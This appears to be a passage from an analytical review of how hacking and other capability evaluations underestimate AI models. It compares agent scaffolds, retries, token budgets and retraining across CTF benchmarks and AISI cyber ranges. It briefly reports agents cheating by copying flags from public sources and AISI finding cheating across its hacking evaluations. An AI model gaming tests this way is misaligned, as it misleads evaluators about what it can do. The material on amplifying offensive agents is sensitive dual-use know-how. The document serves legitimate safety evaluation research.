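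That sentence added 46 points to Flash's score, while Naptime without it had added only 25. Flash could evidently use the tools well enough once the prompt stated the goal, although small models had seemed to gain little from tools because they could not operate them reliably. Glazunov and Brand do think that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit fully. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve in the same way as Flash but gave no score for it. They also did not report adding the sentence to Meta's prompt, so it is unclear whether it would have helped without tools.

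### What caused the gains

| Change | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow, Meta's prompt, 1 against 20 attempts | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Crash detection | GPT-4 Turbo, corrected memory corruption tasks, Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.12 to 0.26 |
| Clearer instructions | Gemini 1.5 Flash, buffer overflow, Naptime, up to 20 attempts | 0.26 to 0.72 |
| Reasoning space and tools together | GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow, 1 attempt | 0.02 to 0.71 |
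| Reasoning space alone | None reported | Unknown |
| Any single tool | None reported | Unknown |

These gains come from different models and tasks, so they cannot be added together. The most important missing test would let GPT-4 Turbo reason freely before answering, but without tools. The ban on reasoning may largely explain why the original scores were so low, because the buffer overflow tasks require exact counting, which is hard to do without writing out the steps. If so, part of Naptime's gain came from removing an unusual restriction, and that gain would overstate the headroom in tests that already let models reason. If most of the gain came from the debugger and the Python tool, any hacking test without them could underestimate a model's ability by as much.

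*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes a later joint exercise in which several governments separated such factors more carefully by varying one condition at a time. Testers ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and InterCode. In some runs they removed the Python tool or the command line, and in others they added instructions to reason step by step. The same design would show what each of Naptime's tools contributed.

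Naptime's best-controlled result is still strong evidence of hidden ability. The models and buffer overflow tasks were the same as in Meta's tests, a program checked the answers, and GPT-4 Turbo still scored 69 to 80 points higher with an equal number of attempts. The gap on the corrected memory corruption tasks was smaller, at 6 to 23 points. Both sets of tasks come from the same benchmark, so headroom can vary widely even within hacking.

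### Exercises and real security research

Glazunov and Brand called the models' vulnerability research "rather basic" and thought that tools like Naptime needed substantial progress before they would affect security researchers' daily work. Every exercise contains a flaw that the model can reach through the program's input, whereas much of the work in a large real system is deciding where to look and understanding what an attacker could control.

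Naptime's results therefore refuted only part of Meta's conclusion. GPT-4 Turbo could do very well on the buffer overflow tasks, so Meta's low scores were misleading. Meta's forecast that models would not soon disrupt hacking may still have been right for the models of early 2024, since these tasks were much easier than attacking real software. For the same reason, Meta was wrong to treat reliable success on such tasks as a sign of a breakthrough. Google later developed Naptime into Big Sleep, an agent that found flaws in real software.

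### Later editions of CyberSecEval

Meta published the next edition of its tests, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), in July 2024. Wan and colleagues credited Naptime with showing that tools and agent scaffolds could improve results, but they kept the small test programs and the single prompt. They listed the lack of tools among the test's limitations and left adding them to future work. Meta's Llama 3 405B scored about 22% higher than GPT-4 Turbo on the exploitation tasks, which Wan and colleagues concluded was not a breakthrough. Because the method had not changed, this second negative finding did little to answer Naptime's criticism.

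The new edition also tested models as autonomous attackers. Llama 3 issued commands on one machine, received the results, and tried to break into another. It never succeeded in exploiting a flaw in 85 runs, and Wan and colleagues judged the risk of autonomous attacks to be low. They had not tried advanced prompting, and they noted that attackers who invested more in prompts, further training or an agent scaffold might do better. This negative finding has the same weakness as the first, although here the model received feedback.

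In a separate study, 62 Meta employees attempted hacking challenges, first without the model and then with it. Novices completed 22% more phases with its help, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model than without it.

CyberSecEval 4 shifted towards defence, though Meta's documentation still lists the exploitation challenges. Meta (2025) added AutoPatchBench, which tests whether models can repair 136 flaws in real C and C++ code. Repairs are harder to check than crashes, and *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) notes that AutoPatchBench's automatic check can reject good repairs and accept bad ones. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests other defensive skills, such as analysing malware.

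Weak test environments remain a problem. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, a 2026 version of the suite in a public collection of evaluation code, leaves out two prototype tests. One only simulated the results of a model's commands, and the other could not confirm that a repair worked. The maintainers also fixed a bug that silently recorded a zero if the judge model wrapped its JSON verdict in extra formatting.

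The 2024 scores come from old models tested on toy programs, so they don't show what current models can do. Newer tests use real software and often let the model revise its work. *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (2024) tested whether six models, working in a self-correction loop, could exploit flaws in a version of Nginx, a widely used web server. Anthropic describes a more recent benchmark, ExploitGym, which covers 898 vulnerabilities that developers have since patched.

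## Hacking competitions solved by simple agents

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks at high-school level. Between March and December 2024, published scores on it rose from 29% to 95%. Each team used different models, so the rise does not measure headroom. But Palisade Research, which reached 95%, also ran GPT-4o with a basic agent and a better one. With one attempt per task, GPT-4o scored 30% with the basic agent and 83% with the better one. By 2026, ordinary coding agents scored within about 5 to 10 points of purpose-built hacking systems.

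### Four scores on different terms

The benchmark's creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 tasks they kept, or 29%. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) reports that the largest Gemini model did only slightly better than an open model, Lemur-70B-Chat. Google's report on the models, *Gemini* (2023), describes hacking tests in which the models had a command line. The best models solved entry-level tasks but struggled with tasks that needed longer exploration and planning.

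In September 2024, Abramovich and colleagues reported that EnIGMA, an agent with special hacking tools, solved 72 of 100 tasks. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) then reported that Palisade solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%), with up to five attempts at each. It compares this result with the earlier scores but does not name EnIGMA's model or state how many attempts the earlier agents had.

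Palisade left out 15 tasks, mostly because they depended on web pages that no longer worked. Counting those tasks as failures would have lowered its score to 81% and cut its lead over EnIGMA from 23 points to 9.

### Palisade's agent

The benchmark's original agent could issue ten commands per task. It saw only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each result. Palisade let the model see everything it had done, with up to 3,500 characters per result. It also installed ordinary security programs that the models had tried to use and made the model reply in a fixed format so its commands would run. Agents had often found a flag but run out of turns before submitting it, so Palisade raised the turn limit.

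The biggest improvement came with a prompting method called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought before each command. The final agent also wrote a plan once and could take 30 turns. GPT-4o handled most of the steps, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, wrote the plan. Turtayev and colleagues report the following results, with percentages rounded down.

| Agent | Model | Attempts | Solved, of 85 |
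|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 (30%) |
| Original | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 (50%) |
| Original | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 (47%) |
| Original | GPT-4 | 10 | 53 (62%) |
| Original | o1-preview | 1 | 49 (57%) |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 1 | 71 (83%) |
| ReAct with plan | GPT-4o, plan by o1-preview | 1 | 76 (89%) |
| ReAct with plan | GPT-4o throughout | 5 | 79 (92%) |
| ReAct with plan | GPT-4o, plan by o1-preview | 5 | 81 (95%) |

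A more elaborate method tried five possible commands at each step and kept the most promising branches, but it did worse, solving only 62 tasks.

Palisade then changed one part of the final agent at a time. Returning to the original way of reading the model's commands lost eight tasks, the most of any change except switching to a smaller model. Those eight failures presumably had more to do with formatting than with hacking. Cutting the limit to ten turns lost four tasks, and removing the plan or the extra software lost three each. Chance could account for differences this small, since Palisade had seen agents solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Palisade never removed the written thoughts from the final agent, so these tests do not measure the effect of the part that Turtayev and colleagues consider most important.

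Turtayev and colleagues write that the agent solved "many challenges in 1-2 turns", but they don't say how many. In a separate check for memorisation, they told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. In another case, the agent used a web address that belonged to a different task, which suggests that the training data included at least part of the benchmark.

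Memorised flags cannot explain most of the result, because the final agent solved at least 72 of the 76 tasks other than those nine. A model might also remember a published method without remembering the flag, which excluding the nine tasks would not reveal, but GPT-4o had the same memory when it scored 30%.

### How much a better model could explain

With one attempt per task, GPT-4o solved 71 tasks using the better agent, up from 26 with the original, a rise of 53 percentage points. This is strong evidence for Palisade's claim that earlier tests had "underelicited" models' hacking ability, at least on easy tasks. Extra attempts helped much less, as GPT-4o reached only 50% with ten attempts using the original agent, well below its result with one attempt using the better agent.

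A better model explains little of the rise from 29% to 95%. With the original agent, GPT-4o scored about the same as Gemini 1.0 had in Google's tests. Palisade's final agent used the stronger o1-preview only to write plans, and it solved just two fewer tasks when GPT-4o replaced o1-preview. o1-preview scored 57%, so even crediting its whole lead over Gemini to the model would account for 28 of the 66 points.

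*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that five weeks of work raised GPT-4o's score from 40% to 92%, but the 40% was GPT-4's score, from before GPT-4o existed. GPT-4o started lower, so its headroom was larger than the paper suggests.

Palisade did not re-run Gemini 1.0, so nobody knows how far Google's test underestimated that model. A weaker model might have gained less from the same agent. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models of different sizes in a modified version of EnIGMA, with one attempt per task. On InterCode-CTF, Qwen3 scored 42% with 8 billion parameters and 66% with 32 billion, so good tools did not make up for a smaller model.

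### EnIGMA's special tools

EnIGMA gives a model commands to turn a compiled program back into readable code, step through it in a debugger, and keep open a connection to a remote server. Palisade prohibited interactive programs, even text editors, and still solved more InterCode-CTF tasks than EnIGMA. These tools are therefore unnecessary for most of the benchmark, but it hardly tests the skills they support. Only one of Palisade's 85 tasks involved attacking a compiled program, where a debugger helps most.

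Comparisons on harder tasks have produced conflicting results. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares EnIGMA with D-CIPHER, a system that divides the work among three agents, on a set of university-level tasks called NYU CTF Bench. D-CIPHER's published score was 19.0% and EnIGMA's was 13.5%, and the survey attributes the difference to D-CIPHER's design. But when Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran both systems in *CTFusion* with the same three models, three attempts and roughly the same budget, EnIGMA scored higher with every model, averaging about 16% against D-CIPHER's 13%. D-CIPHER's higher published score may therefore have come from its model or test conditions rather than its design.

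Lee and colleagues also show how a new tool can produce false headroom. When they gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its score rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from a public source. Both systems scored less than half as well in live competitions, where no solutions were online yet, although the live tasks may have been harder.

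### Palisade's tournaments

In March 2025, Palisade invited outside teams to enter their own AI agents against people in two hacking competitions. Petrov and Volkov wanted to know whether open competition would find abilities that a single group of testers might miss.

The first competition had 20 challenges, a prize pool of $7,500 and 403 registered teams. Palisade chose the difficulty so that its own InterCode agent would solve about half, but the agent solved 14. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19, and the best ranked 20th overall. Development time made little difference. Of these four, one was CAI, whose team had spent about 500 hours designing it, and another had taken 17 hours. A third was Palisade's second entry, the coding agent Claude Code with a prompt for hacking competitions. The challenges were too easy to show which of the four was best.

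A week later, some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, which had 62 challenges and more than 8,000 human teams. CAI solved 20, while Palisade's Claude Code entry solved 5 and its InterCode agent solved 2. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its software for that. This may not fully explain Palisade's low scores, because about 20 challenges required no such interaction.

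If Palisade had tested alone, it would have reported 8% instead of 32%. Even testers who specialise in elicitation can badly underestimate what current agents can do. Petrov and Volkov do not say whether the teams used the same models, so the gap may partly reflect differences between models rather than headroom.

The results of an open competition also depend on who enters. Palisade invited nine companies that build hacking agents, and none accepted, although CAI's team entered uninvited. Testing whether an agent can solve a contest's challenges takes little effort, however. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes a beginners' contest whose organisers thought language models would not be much help. Macaulay and colleagues later built an agent that solved twenty of the contest's challenges in under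 ten minutes.

### Ordinary coding agents in 2026

*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) examines how much specialised hacking systems improve on an ordinary coding agent that uses the same model. The study used 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications from the security company XBOW, with a new random flag in each so that a model could not succeed by recalling an old one. It ran three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, with GPT-5 and a limit of $0.75 per task.

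Codex did best, solving 70 tasks (67.3%) in each of two runs. MAPTA, a system with separate agents for planning, attacking and checking, had a published score of 76.9% with GPT-5, 9.6 points higher. PentestGPT V2, which searches through possible attacks and keeps a structured memory, scored about 5.2 points higher than Codex when both used GPT-5.2.

These gaps are uncertain because the study took the specialised systems' scores from earlier papers, which used different budgets. Codex's results also varied between runs. It solved the same number of tasks in both GPT-5 runs, but 22 tasks were solved in only one of them. This implies a standard deviation of about three tasks in a single run's total. The 5.2-point gap is about five tasks, so chance could plausibly explain it. The 9.6-point gap is about ten tasks, which is harder to explain by chance.

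Specialised systems therefore probably still help, but the choice of ordinary agent can matter as much. In the first run, Codex solved 13 more tasks than OpenCode, a larger gap than MAPTA's lead over Codex. Adding security instructions to Codex's prompt made it slightly worse. Two runs of plain Codex together solved 81 tasks, one more than MAPTA's published result. An attacker who can retry and tell when an attempt has succeeded might therefore not need a specialised system, although MAPTA cost less per task.

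Headroom from scaffold design appears to have shrunk since Palisade gained 53 points with GPT-4o, but coding agents now come with many of the features that Palisade had to add, such as the ability to run code, read the output and revise an approach. A good coding agent therefore already gives evaluators much of the benefit, which they may still miss if they use a bare loop.

The drop from 9.6 to 5.2 points is also weak evidence that the advantage is declining. MAPTA's lead over Codex with GPT-5 equals 29% of the tasks Codex left unsolved, and PentestGPT V2's lead with GPT-5.2 equals 26%. By this measure, the advantage hardly changed, and the absolute gap narrowed mainly because Codex had fewer tasks left to solve.

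Newer models improved the same agent much more. Codex averaged 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The spending limit rose too, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks (86%) for no more than $0.75 each. Outside testers may still find hidden ability in recent models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites reports that third parties used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability than pre-release tests had found.

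### Cybench and other saturated tests

Cybench's 40 tasks come from professional competitions and are much harder than InterCode-CTF's, but the best models now solve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers 35 of them. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber results, both Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task on every attempt, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about frontier models.

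Cybench can still distinguish weaker models. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models solved between 17% and 27% of the tasks with ten attempts. The report concludes that frontier models in general have limited ability on professional-level challenges, but Anthropic's results contradict this conclusion.

A saturated test hides headroom and cannot rank the strongest models or scaffolds. The few remaining failures may come from broken tasks, since Zhuo and colleagues found faults in 6% of the challenges across InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. If a leading model does badly on such a test, the testers should suspect their own set-up first.

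Stricter test conditions can spread the scores out again. *CT0* divides Cybench into 171 guided subtasks and allows one attempt at each on a small budget, which lowers the strongest comparison model's score to 56.1%. These limits help to compare models, but a low score under them is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

A perfect score does not show that a model can carry out a whole attack, and competitions leave out much of what makes real operations difficult. Macaulay and colleagues describe a 2026 contest in which the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the three it missed, one required playing a game on a physical console and another required manipulating the organisers in person.

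Scores on harder replacements are rising quickly toward the maximum. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* traces scores on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on flaws in real software, from about 20% in June 2025 to 83.1% in April 2026. Scores on ExploitGym still have room to rise. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol's score there as 25 with a two-hour limit and 35 with six hours, so a tester who stopped at two hours would have missed 10 points.

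## Experiments that raise the token budget

Two studies in 2026 measured how much models' scores rise when each attempt is allowed more tokens. In hacking, recent models kept solving more tasks as the budget rose to 50 million tokens per attempt, far beyond the usual limits. In other fields, the average gains ranged from almost nothing to about 12 percentage points. The largest gain was on an exam of expert knowledge that models took without tools, although the step-chain model predicts more headroom in tasks that need tools. Much of this discrepancy disappears when gains are measured from the same starting budget.

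### Hacking tasks at 50 million tokens

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published results from their private hacking tests, run with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so both groups condensed the earlier history of each run to let it continue.

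The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra budget than older ones, many of which stopped improving early because they lost track of their progress, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks. AISI estimates that recent models can make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

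Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. AISI gives an example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, another 10 points would require a budget of about 180 million tokens.

Single runs are still cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none cost more than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. Repeating runs adds to the expense, but at $10 per run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, so a developer saves little by capping a test at 2 or 3 million tokens.

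Irregular also proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, this cost fell as the budget grew, because more runs succeeded, and then rose as extra tokens prolonged runs that had little chance of succeeding. AISI suggests choosing the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. But a well-funded attacker might pay more to solve a task that cheaper runs can't solve.

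The study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, although the upward trend was clear. Long runs may also give agents more time to find ways to cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so some successes late in a run may overstate what the models can do.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

To see whether larger budgets help outside hacking, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times with the same scaffold and could submit up to 999 answers per run. Half the runs included feedback on whether each answer was right. A separate model ended a run if it classified three answers in a row as equivalent.

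McFadyen and colleagues tested the six models on five benchmarks: HealthBench (medical conversations), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions from many subjects), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). The models had no tools on HLE or HealthBench. The researchers removed HLE's multiple-choice questions so that a model could not reach the right answer by trying every option.

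The table compares the largest budget in the study with the budget that published evaluations usually allow. Where the usual budget is a range, the table uses the top of that range. The last column shows the rough gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget tested, tokens | Increase in budget | Average gain, points | Points per tenfold increase |
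|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On both HLE and FrontierMath, the spread in gains across the six models was nearly as large as the average gain. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two tasks. Newer models may also have seen some of FrontierMath's public problems in training.

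For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's earlier results, which cover ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at the 50-million-token cap. A model counted as still improving if the last doubling of the budget added more than about 0.3 points. This is a low bar, but the full headroom on these tasks must still be larger than the study measured. All six models on TerminalBench were also still improving at their cap.

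### Why an exam gained more than the software tests

Scores rose far more on HLE than on the two software benchmarks, partly because HLE's usual budget is small. Published tests of software engineering already allow millions of tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues could raise the budget only by a factor of 1.4 or 1.9, compared with 78 on HLE. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rose slightly more on TerminalBench than on HLE, although the TerminalBench rate is extrapolated from a very small budget increase. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro still rose much less.

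AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from summer 2026, reports a larger improvement on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro than the table does. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The two results are compatible because the table starts at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, after most of the improvement had already happened.

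The 25% is also probably a relative increase, although AISI does not say so. AISI gives a similar figure, about 22%, for mathematics and academic tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that FrontierMath scores rose by 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, to 62.5%. That implies a starting score of about 51% and a relative increase of 23%, close to AISI's figure. If the 25% is also relative, scores on the software benchmarks rose by about 13 points, since they ended at around 66%.

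Comparing HLE and software from the same starting budget removes most of the apparent conflict with the step-chain model. If AISI's 22% figure applies to HLE, scores on the exam rose 7 or 8 points between 1 million and 5 million tokens. That is about 11 points per tenfold increase in tokens, compared with about 13 for software. However, the difference is too small to confirm the step-chain model.

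### Repeated answers and feedback

The gain on HLE is also less surprising given how a model uses the extra tokens. Without tools, it cannot run an experiment or look up a fact, so it uses much of the extra budget to submit more answers. Models needed 12 or 13 submissions on HLE to get 90% of the improvement that repeated answers could bring, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro.

Raising the token budget on HLE added 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 when it did not. Without this feedback, a model may settle on a wrong answer instead of continuing to search. The run-ending rule stopped 98% of the HLE runs without feedback because the model kept repeating itself, and only 2% ran out of tokens.

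Even the 8.3 points probably overstate what an ordinary user would gain. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its answers was right, even if the model never learned which one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, however, a language model choosing among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

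Lenient marking does not explain the HLE gain. Two stronger models checked a sample of the marks and found that the original marker had wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

Feedback made little difference on FrontierMath, where scores rose 11.9 points with it and 11.4 without. The models could run code, so they could probably test many of their own ideas. AISI concludes that extra compute seems to help most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in hacking, coding and mathematics. The flat curve on HealthBench fits this explanation, as do the HLE results with feedback. Five benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of being able to check work from the effects of other differences, such as task length or marking quality.

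Testers must also decide whether to use a token budget on one long run or several short ones. In AISI's hypothetical example, one run of 50 million tokens has a 30% chance of success. The same budget would cover 25 runs of 2 million tokens, and if each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. But if the model always solves the same 5% of tasks, the success rate stays at 5% however many times the runs are repeated.

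McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their recorded runs that splitting the full budget into ten shorter runs raised success by 19 points on HLE, but by only 6 on TerminalBench and 3 on each of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens. Many short attempts are therefore a poor substitute for long ones on tasks that take a lot of work. The study did not repeat this analysis for hacking, but the late successes there suggest the same problem.

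### Task length and the time horizon

A fixed budget is most likely to cut off long tasks. AISI examined 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. If T is the time a skilled person needs, the tokens required grow roughly as

T^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0.

Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These round numbers rise faster than the fitted formula, which implies that a 40-hour week of work needs at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour. Even the formula may be too steep, because agents solve short tasks more often, so AISI has more successful runs of those tasks from which to pick the one that used the fewest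 tokens.

The link between task length and tokens affects AISI's estimates of time horizons in hacking, which use an 80% success rate. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI has had to revise its estimates of the trend repeatedly, according to its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

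These estimates all use the 2.5-million-token cap, which AISI acknowledges understates what the models can do. AISI keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over time. Without the cap, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon in the usual way.

In its summer post, AISI used a statistical fit to estimate horizons at several budgets. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. A company that set a capability threshold at 8 hours could therefore place one of the best models above or below it, depending on the budget.

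Tokens cannot have been the only limit, however. If they had been, a budget 20 times as large would have lengthened the horizons at least 20-fold under AISI's formula. They grew six- or sevenfold, which suggests that the models also lacked the ability or reliability to finish many of the longer tasks.

The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A horizon that doubles every 4 months at the lower budget would double every 2.5 months at the higher one. The lower budget therefore hides more of the ability of newer models, and a test that keeps the same budget becomes less informative with each generation.

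The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took 8 hours or more. Human experts had been timed on few of those six, so the task lengths are partly guesses. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, so its headroom on them can't be measured. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under the same cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

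### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

The Last Ones is a harder test of long attacks than the capture-the-flag tasks. The agent starts with initial access to a company's network and must take sensitive data from a protected database. The network is small and undefended, and AISI notes that its ranges do not penalise an agent for setting off alerts.

No model that AISI tested could complete this range with fewer than 30 million tokens. More tokens did not help every model, though. Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level, which suggests that it lacked the skills to continue.

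In April 2026, AISI ran the range with 100 million tokens and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. By May, a newer version of the model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed that range, but the improvement does not measure headroom because the model had changed.

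AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* explains that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that AISI did not plant a way in. The results appeared in December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

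GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A cap of 50 million tokens, a very generous budget nine months earlier, would have stopped at least half of the runs before they succeeded and lowered the model's score from 100% to 50% or less. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost more, at $429.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than it should have been because it still has no human defenders and a set-up error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. But Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore weak evidence that it could not complete the range under any conditions.

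### Biology, chemistry and AI research

None of the seven benchmarks tests hazardous biology or chemistry. HealthBench is the closest in subject, but it is a weak substitute because it marks replies in medical conversations against physician-written criteria and involves no laboratory planning or biological software. All six models stopped improving on HealthBench within its usual budget of 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked knowledge, the marking may have been unable to detect further improvement, or the scaffold may have suited the task poorly.

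On HealthBench, splitting the budget into ten runs and keeping the best result raised the pass rate from 50% to 78%, which seems to contradict the flat curve. Some of this 28-point gain may be noise. The marking errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale where full marks are 1, and keeping the best of ten results favours answers that the marker scored too generously. McFadyen and colleagues found that the errors were about as often too high as too low and argued that they would cancel out, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten.

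HLE is probably a better guide to written biology and chemistry exams, because its questions are difficult and have definite answers. HLE scores rose by 8.3 points without feedback, so such exams may have moderate headroom if testers usually allow only one short answer. Results on computational biology tasks might be more like those on FrontierMath, where models can test their ideas with code.

Coverage of autonomous AI research is only slightly better, since TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test just some of the skills it requires. The hacking results are the most direct evidence in these studies about a hazardous ability, but they all come from runs where the model found out when it had succeeded. Nobody can therefore compare hacking with the exams when the model gets no feedback.

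## Experiments that retrain the model or improve the agent

Changing the prompt or token budget leaves the model unchanged, so it reveals only part of the model's headroom. Someone who has a model's weights can also train it further, and anyone who runs an agent can rewrite its instructions and software. Two experiments from 2025 measured what such changes add. On easy hacking tasks, cheap improvements to an agent raised its success rate from 0.58 to about 0.81. A far more expensive attempt to retrain an open model improved its biology scores substantially but hardly changed its hacking scores. This is the opposite of what the step-chain argument predicts, and much of the reversal comes from what the model could already do before training.

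### Five ways to improve a hacking agent

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with less than $36 of computing (8 hours on an H100 AI chip). They assumed the attacker had no help from experts or stronger models and could learn only from the agent's own successes and failures.

The agent used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct. With up to 20 turns and one attempt per task, it solved 58% of 36 test tasks from InterCode-CTF. Wei and colleagues kept another 54 tasks for practice and compared five methods:

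- Repeated attempts: the agent starts again from scratch until it succeeds.
- More turns: each attempt can last longer.
- Prompt refinement: after a failure, the model reads the record of the run and writes advice for its next attempt.
- Self-training: the model trains on its own successful runs from the practice tasks.
- Workflow refinement: the model rewrites part of the scaffold and tests each version on the practice tasks.

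The scores below are calculated from the average number of test tasks the agent failed. The starting score is 0.55 or 0.58, depending on the set of runs.

| Method | Comparison | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | 1 against 10 attempts | 0.58 to 0.81 |
| Prompt refinement | 1 against 10 attempts | 0.55 to 0.81 |
| More turns | 20 against 30 turns, 1 attempt | 0.55 to 0.58 |
| Workflow refinement | Original against refined scaffold, 1 attempt | 0.55 to 0.63 |
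| Self-training | Before and after 5 passes through the data, 1 attempt | 0.55 to 0.53 |

Wei and colleagues report that the full budget can raise the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms. Most of the gain from prompt refinement, which they consider the most dangerous method, comes from the extra attempts. Its lead over plain repetition was less than one task at every number of attempts from two to ten. Each attempt with refinement also uses more of the budget, which covers at most 15 attempts with refinement and up to 33 without.

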